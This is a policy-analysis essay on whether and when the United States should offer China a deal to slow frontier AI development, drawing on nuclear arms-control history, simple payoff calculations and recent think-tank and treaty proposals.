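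Only one company slowed down in this case, and it did so without a deal. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable AI.

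In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project used a model to estimate that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5% to 7% of six weeks. Ma's prediction that no company would slow down was wrong, at least for Anthropic, but the estimate supports the more common worry that one company can achieve little alone. A delay this small is better for showing rivals that Anthropic is serious than for giving safety researchers more time.

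### Comparing the cases

| Case | When the leader might have expected to lose its lead | Terms the leader proposed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1946 | In 3 to 20 years | Laggard accepts controls, then leader gives up its bombs | Refused, Soviet bomb in 1949 |
| MIRVs, 1970 | Within several years | No tests or deployment, after the leader had tested | No ban, Soviet MIRVs by 1975 |
| Battleships, 1921 | Whenever Congress stopped paying | Everyone scraps ships, with a fixed ratio of 5:5:3 | Accepted, lasted until 1936 |
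| AI, 2026 | Within months, or not at all | None from the government | Talks, but no limits on development |

Hughes and Baruch both made their offers while the United States was ahead, but only Hughes succeeded, so offering early was not enough. Japan expected to lose a building race, whereas the Soviet Union expected to get the bomb and so had more to lose by agreeing to stay behind. Hughes also offered immediate cuts to the American fleet, and Japan could watch them happen. AI in 2026 is closer to Baruch's situation in 1946 on both points, because China has a record of catching up and outsiders cannot easily see whether a developer has stopped.

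The atomic bomb and MIRVs suggest that leaders tend to overestimate how long they will stay ahead. But those episodes are famous partly because the leader's advantage disappeared so soon, and leads that lasted as long as expected attract less attention. A fair test would have to include those leads, as well as other leading countries, since all four cases involve the United States.

One of the two early offers succeeded, which is the expected result if every offer has an even chance whatever its timing. Even two successes would prove little, because under that assumption they would occur a quarter of the time. The MIRV case included no serious offer, and the AI case is unfinished. No one can test whether an earlier offer than the one in 1946, or a sincere one in 1970, would have succeeded.

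Zaidi and Dafoe treat the early history of nuclear control as a single observation, because one large shock could have changed the outcome. They recommend studying how the people involved formed their beliefs and made decisions, rather than drawing lessons from the result. Read this way, the cases are good evidence that leaders misjudge their leads and that both sides favor terms that suit their own position, but weak evidence about whether different timing would have produced a deal.

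The comparison with nuclear weapons has further limits. A country that can reliably retaliate after a nuclear attack gains little from having more bombs than its rival, so the Soviet Union did not need to match the American arsenal to be safe. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. Governments controlled nuclear technology in its early decades, whereas private companies lead in AI and already sell it around the world. A lead in AI could therefore be worth more than a lead in bombs was, and would be harder for a government to trade away.

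## Offering early, late or never

A leader that waits to make its offer gets worse terms as its lead shrinks. Waiting could still be worthwhile, because evidence of danger may build up and inspection tools may improve in the meantime.

### One offer and three possible dates

Suppose the leader can make only one offer: now, in six months or in a year. The laggard accepts if it believes the race is dangerous, and otherwise the two sides race. There is a 20% chance that it believes this now, rising to 50% in six months and 80% in a year. Each half-year of waiting carries a 5% risk of catastrophe. As in the running example, a race is worth 60 points in total, and a deal adds 30 points, which the two sides split equally.

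If the leader's share of a race is *s* and the chance of acceptance is *p*, an offer is worth 60*s* + 15*p* points to the leader, multiplied by the chance of reaching the time of the offer without a catastrophe. An offer today is worth 42 + 3 = 45 points. The table compares a lead that shrinks fast with one that shrinks slowly.

| Month of the offer | Chance of acceptance | Race share, fast decline | Leader's expected points | Race share, slow decline | Leader's expected points |
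|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 70% | 45.0 | 70% | 45.0 |
| 6 | 50% | 60% | 41.3 | 67% | 45.3 |
| 12 | 80% | 50% | 37.9 | 64% | 45.5 |

With the fast decline, the leader should make its offer today, even though the laggard is four times as likely to accept in a year as it is now. With the slow decline, waiting a year is slightly better. Waiting is better only if the leader's share stays above about 63%. Better inspections would have little effect on these results. If they raised the value of a deal in a year from 90 points to 95, waiting a year would be worth 39.7 points with the fast decline and 47.3 with the slow one.

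Anyone who cares only about avoiding catastrophe would want the late offer in both cases. The total risk is 34% if the leader makes its offer today, 29% if it waits six months and 24% if it waits a year. The leader's best date can therefore be the worst one for everyone else.

The example also overstates the case for an early offer. It assumes that a leader whose offer fails today can race at once and take 70% of what survives, whereas a leader that waits a year can take only 50%. But developers keep racing while they wait. If the laggard will catch up during the race anyway, the leader's share is already lower than 70%. If the race is worth the same to the leader whenever it makes its offer, only the gain from a deal matters, which is 3 points for an offer today, 7.1 in six months and 10.8 in a year. Under that assumption, a leader that can make only one offer should wait.

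### When the leader can ask again

Governments can usually make more than one offer. If a refusal doesn't hurt the leader, offering early is never worse than waiting, because the other side might accept immediately, and if it refuses, the leader can still do what it would have done anyway. With the slow decline, a leader that offers today and again in a year can expect 47.2 points, compared with 45.5 if it makes only the later offer. The total risk of catastrophe also falls, from 24% to 22%.

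A laggard that already believes in the danger might refuse the first offer because it expects a second. With the slow decline, it would gain almost nothing by waiting, since today's terms and next year's are both worth about 33 points to it. With the fast decline, the leader can again prevent the delay by offering the laggard the roughly 41 points it would get by waiting.

Delay is therefore justified only if an early offer does harm. With the slow decline, a laggard that refuses today has a 75% chance of accepting in a year. The early offer is a mistake only if the first refusal lowers that chance below about 59%. If the race is worth the same to the leader at every date, the threshold is about 72%, so even a small drop would make the early offer a mistake.

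An early offer could do harm in several ways. A government that has rejected a proposal in public may find it embarrassing to accept the same proposal later. The laggard may take the offer as a sign that the leader is losing its lead. The leader may make concessions just to start talks, and may be unable to withdraw them if the talks fail. An early deal can also fail after signing, as in the version of Gan's game where the threat to resume racing is not credible for the first six months.

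The leader's other demands also matter. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry soon attacked Amodei's September essay, which paired a slowdown with tighter chip controls. This suggests that pressure can undermine a proposal, but it is weak evidence that early offers do harm, because the proposal came from a company and nobody knows how Beijing would have responded to one without the chip controls.

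Private talks avoid some of these drawbacks. Diplomats can find out whether the other side is interested before either president has to accept or reject anything in public.

### The case for starting now

Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) makes a version of the repeated-offer argument. It sees little downside in raising the subject with China immediately, and thinks the greater risk is to leave it until too late. It proposed five results for the September talks:

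- a channel for urgent warnings about AI safety
- a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" that would require both countries to slow down
- a working group on slowing AI development, with a date for its next meeting
- a joint declaration that both countries should publish research on keeping AI under control
- a statement by the two presidents

These would prepare for a later offer without immediately limiting AI development. The definition would matter most because it would settle in advance what kind of evidence should trigger a slowdown. The September summit created the channel but left its scope unclear.

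The think tank argues that the two governments don't need to trust each other. The Chinese Communist Party mainly wants to stay in power, and an AI system that caused chaos across China could threaten its rule. The party probably worries less about Chinese developers, which it thinks it can control, than about an American company rushing out a dangerous model. It therefore has a selfish reason to want a say in how American companies manage the risk.

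The Center for American Progress also suggests that the United States might publish its research on controlling AI even if China did not, because Chinese developers could use it to make their own models safer. Publishing it would show good faith and, unlike sharing chips or access to models, would do little to help China catch up, although some control techniques also make models more useful.

Critics of restraint talks expect China to act in bad faith and doubt that anyone could monitor an agreement. On September 8, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". If that is his only reason, it is worth finding out whether China would pause. But a government may give this reason because it is convenient, and would find another if China agreed.

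A different argument for haste is that rules will become harder to enforce. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay by Charlie Andrade, begins with why American tariffs and export controls failed to get companies out of China. By the time the government acted, it was dealing with tens of thousands of exporters, and companies had built supply chains that they could reroute through Vietnam or Mexico. Andrade counts only about two dozen organizations at the frontier of AI in the United States and China, most of them close to their governments. A rule agreed now would therefore be enforceable, but one agreed in five years might not be, because open-weight models and foreign sales are spreading the technology.

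This argument does not depend on who is ahead, so it applies even to a leader with a stable lead. Its weak point is the forecast, because the cost of training the best models has kept the number of frontier developers small and could continue to do so. Andrade's proposed rules are also much milder than a pause. They include shared tests for dangerous abilities and a requirement that humans approve and oversee any AI system that improves itself.

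Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official, argues in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* that the United States already has enough leverage for a narrow deal. When he visited China before the May 2026 summit, every official and expert he met complained about American technology policy, which he took as a sign that the policy was working. He recommends cooperating on runaway AI and AI weapons and competing without restraint on everything else. His argument supports making an early offer, but not one that slows the race.

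### Waiting until time is worth more

A month of extra time may be more useful later, when researchers have more dangerous systems to study. For this reason, Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023. The models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a sophisticated way, so studying them to prevent such behavior would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are extremely useful for this research.

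The short essay *Slowing AI* agrees that extra time is usually more valuable near the end, when governments are more likely to take the danger seriously and researchers know better what they are dealing with. But most ways of gaining time now do not reduce the time that can be gained later. A policy that slows AI today would probably make similar policies more likely in future. The exception is a leader's lead, because a leader that gives up three months of it now cannot give up the same three months later.

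That is a good reason for a leader not to pause alone too early, but a weaker reason to delay an offer, because an offer doesn't reduce the lead unless the laggard accepts. Even then, a deal that freezes both sides may not use up the lead.

The pause can also start later than the offer. The two sides could agree now to pause when AI reaches a particular level, such as doing most AI research without human help. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* similarly wanted the tools for a slowdown ready in case one becomes necessary, as Fortune (2026) reported.

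If a leader that is losing ground signs early but the pause starts later, the laggard keeps catching up until the pause begins and may then ask for new terms. The agreement would therefore have to settle both sides' positions during the pause, or limit chips until it starts.

### Building strength first

Some American policy experts want the US to increase its lead over China before negotiating seriously. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the May 2026 summit, McGuire expects China to refuse meaningful limits as long as it thinks it can catch up. McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, estimates that China is eight months behind and that much tighter export controls could increase the gap to 18 or 24 months.

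With a much larger lead, American AI might seem to threaten China's security, and Beijing would then value even modest limits on it. McGuire also expects China to comply more reliably in that case, because it would fear that superior American AI would detect cheating and help the United States retaliate.

McGuire rejects two other ways of changing China's mind. Loosening the controls would let China catch up and leave the United States hoping that China behaved well. Waiting for an AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis would mean relying on a disaster, although it might work, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements within a year of that crisis after making no progress before it.

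The main evidence for this view is the AI dialogue that the United States and China held in Geneva in 2024. The United States sent technical experts to discuss shared risks, while China sent diplomats, who complained about export controls. McGuire concludes that China uses safety talks to seek technology. If so, starting early has a real drawback, but the remedy is to keep export controls out of the talks rather than to delay the talks. McGuire supports an immediate dialogue, provided it covers only safety and the United States tightens its export controls at the same time.

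Anthropic similarly argued in May that the prospects for productive engagement with China are best when the American lead is large. It added that a close race would push companies to release models without enough testing and make governments reluctant to regulate them. However, Amodei's September plan did not require a lead of 12 to 24 months before a slowdown.

Building strength first is a gamble on whether the controls will work. Suppose the leader's share of a race is 70% today and in a year will be 85% if the controls succeed or 50% if they fail. Suppose also that each half-year carries a 5% risk and that the laggard would sign either today or in a year. A deal today is worth 57 points to the leader, while a deal in a year is worth 59.6 if the controls succeed and 40.6 if they fail. Waiting is better only if the controls have at least an 86% chance of success. If failure would reduce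 the share only to 64%, they need a 77% chance. McGuire would reply that no serious deal is available today, in which case the leader gives up much less by waiting.

A larger lead also makes equal terms less likely, and China may not accept worse ones. If the United States uses pressure as a threat, as Goldstein and Salib recommend, it matters whether the offer or the controls come first. A leader that makes its offer first can threaten new controls if the laggard refuses. Once the controls are in force, the leader can only offer to lift them, which would help the laggard catch up.

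### How the size of the lead limits the deal

A bigger lead can also make the leader less willing to keep a promise. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a leader that shares discoveries with a laggard in return for the laggard staying out of the race. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear energy and checks that they are not making weapons.

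In the model, each state has a stock of AI knowledge, and the leader starts some number of discoveries ahead. Each period, a state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery and may cause an accident that harms both states. The two states split the income from knowledge they both have, and the leader keeps all the income from what only it knows. At some unknown point, a discovery turns out to be transformative AI, which ends the race. The winner then benefits in every later period, and the loser suffers a loss.

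Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts research, the deal ends permanently and the two states go back to being rivals. This deal is weaker than a restraint deal because the leader never slows down. It still reduces the danger, because only one state is experimenting and the other receives technology that the leader has already tested.

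Whether such a deal can hold depends on the gap and on how much ordinary AI advances are worth:

- **Low value:** A large enough gap prevents a race. The laggard has so little chance of winning that research is not worth the cost, even if the leader shares nothing.
- **Middle range:** If the stakes of transformative AI are also high, a deal may hold only when the gap is neither too small nor too large. A leader that is far ahead would rather race than share, and a laggard that is close behind would rather try to win.
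- **High value:** Both states race whatever the gap.

In one numerical example from the middle range, the deal holds only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. With a gap of one, the laggard prefers to race, and with a gap of three or more, the leader does. In this example, losing the race means a loss of 4 per period, and winning is worth 1. If the loss is only 1, the leader prefers racing at every gap. Higher stakes make the deal easier because the leader has more to lose if the laggard wins.

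A deal can therefore become possible as the lead shrinks, then impossible as it shrinks further. A leader three discoveries ahead could not credibly promise to share, but it could once the gap fell to two. At one, it would be too late. Increasing the lead from two to three would rule out the deal, which is the opposite of what McGuire expects. McGuire's strategy works better in the low-value case, where a laggard that falls far enough behind gives up. AI already earns its developers large revenues, which is evidence against that case, but nobody has measured where the United States and China fall in the model.

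Stafford and Trager also explain why paying the laggard in cash may fail. If the leader pays the laggard not to do research, the gap grows with every discovery. The leader can stop paying once the laggard is too far behind to return to the race. The laggard foresees this and plans to resume research just before that point. The leader foresees that and plans to stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies at each earlier stage, so neither side would sign. A single large payment fails because the laggard can take the money and keep racing.

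Sharing technology avoids this by keeping the laggard close enough to threaten a return to the race. But staying close also helps the laggard make new demands, so money looked safer when the danger was a laggard growing stronger. Whether money or technology is the better offer depends on which side is more likely to break the deal. Money can still work if discoveries come slowly, because the laggard can then expect payments for a long time.

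A deal can sometimes work without perfect inspections. In one version of the model, the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing research. A deal is still possible if transformative AI is probably far off or accidents are damaging, because the laggard then gains little by cheating. In another version, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares one on a fixed schedule. That deal can collapse through bad luck, because a leader that has made no progress may have nothing new to share and will look as if it is cheating.

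The historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and received help with civilian nuclear energy. The first American and Soviet drafts only banned the spread of nuclear weapons. Other countries objected to giving up the option of nuclear weapons for nothing, and several were close enough to a bomb for their objections to matter. The two superpowers then added provisions on sharing peaceful nuclear technology. About 40 countries can make nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

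American and Soviet promises to defend their allies may also help explain that success. Some studies find that countries given civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons. And the treaty mostly required smaller powers to accept second place, often under the protection of a larger one. China has no such protector, and Stafford and Trager acknowledge that major powers will not take all the risks that protected states accept.

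### Trading the lead for a halt

A leader that thinks the race is extremely dangerous may care more about stopping it than about staying ahead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty on this basis in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes superintelligence would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with current methods. They acknowledge that their agreement would give up the American lead.

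The treaty would create a coalition led by the United States and China and open to all countries. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, less than the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ used to train DeepSeek's R1 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The treaty would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. People could keep using existing models, and the halt could last for decades.

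Scher and colleagues give three main reasons not to wait. Nobody can predict when a model will become dangerous, so a halt planned for the last safe moment may come too late. Chips will spread, and governments may build secret data centers. And once a dangerous model exists, a deal has to control how people use it as well as how they train new ones, which requires much more intrusive inspections.

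Better algorithms add to the problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI falls by a factor of three each year. A limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year of further research, and to about two after two years, to give the same protection. Inspection tools may improve during a delay, but inspection also gets harder.

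The draft was meant to halt progress before AI could substantially automate AI research, but AI is already helping to build its successors, as Amodei warned in September. A treaty with the same aims would now have to restrict the use of existing models for research, not just the training of new ones.

A leader gives up less by accepting equality as its lead shrinks. Suppose the halt would leave the two sides with equal shares and a 10% risk of catastrophe, making it worth 45 points out of 100 to each. A leader that would get a 70% share by racing should accept the halt if it thinks the race carries a risk of catastrophe above about 36%. The threshold falls to 25% if the leader would get 60%, and to 10% if it would get half. The leader may therefore become willing to accept equality only once it has little lead left to trade. A halt lasting decades would also delay the benefits of more advanced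 AI, which would raise all three thresholds.

Stopping alone would not make the leader much safer. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A deal between the United States and China would last perhaps a couple of years without enforcement elsewhere, because developers in other countries would catch up.

They accept that neither government is worried enough to sign now. They propose starting with easy steps, such as sharing information and building confidence, and adding stricter limits as political support grows. This resembles the early talks that the Center for American Progress recommends, though the two plans aim for very different outcomes.

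### The case for never offering

If a leader thinks racing carries a 10% risk, the same as a deal would, it sees no surplus to share, and the cost of inspections makes the deal worse than racing. Offering the deal earlier or later would not help unless the leader's view of the danger changed.

President Trump's public statements are close to this position. Ten days before the September summit, he wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) sided with Trump's instinct that winning matters most. Slowing down is indeed a gift to the laggard if the danger is small and the laggard would keep going.

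A leader that expects to win decisively may also refuse a deal because it might be able to slow down on its own. Suppose it would get 95% of what survives a race. A deal that split the surplus equally would give it 72 points, 15 more than racing. But if it could cut the risk to 15% by itself and still keep 90% of what survives, it would get 76.5 points and have no reason to share anything with the laggard.

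This makes sense only if the leader is that far ahead and uses the lead to slow down. With a lag of three to seven months, neither American companies nor the US government can count on that. Competition among American companies would also make it hard for any one of them to slow down, however far behind China was.

Deciding never to make an offer also limits what a later government can do, because a government that rules out a deal has little reason to develop inspection tools or keep track of chips. If a government changed its mind after an accident, it could make an offer immediately but might need one to two years to build what the deal required. Preparing is therefore useful even to a leader that thinks it will probably never want a deal, as long as the preparation is cheap.

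A leader that sees no extra danger in racing might still sign a deal if the laggard were frightened enough to give up part of its share. Suppose the leader would get a 70% share by racing and puts the risk of a race at 10%, while the laggard puts that risk at 40%. By their own estimates, a deal that gave the leader 75% would make both better off, since the leader would get a larger share and the laggard would get what it saw as a much safer future. China has shown no sign of wanting to make such a concession for American restraint.
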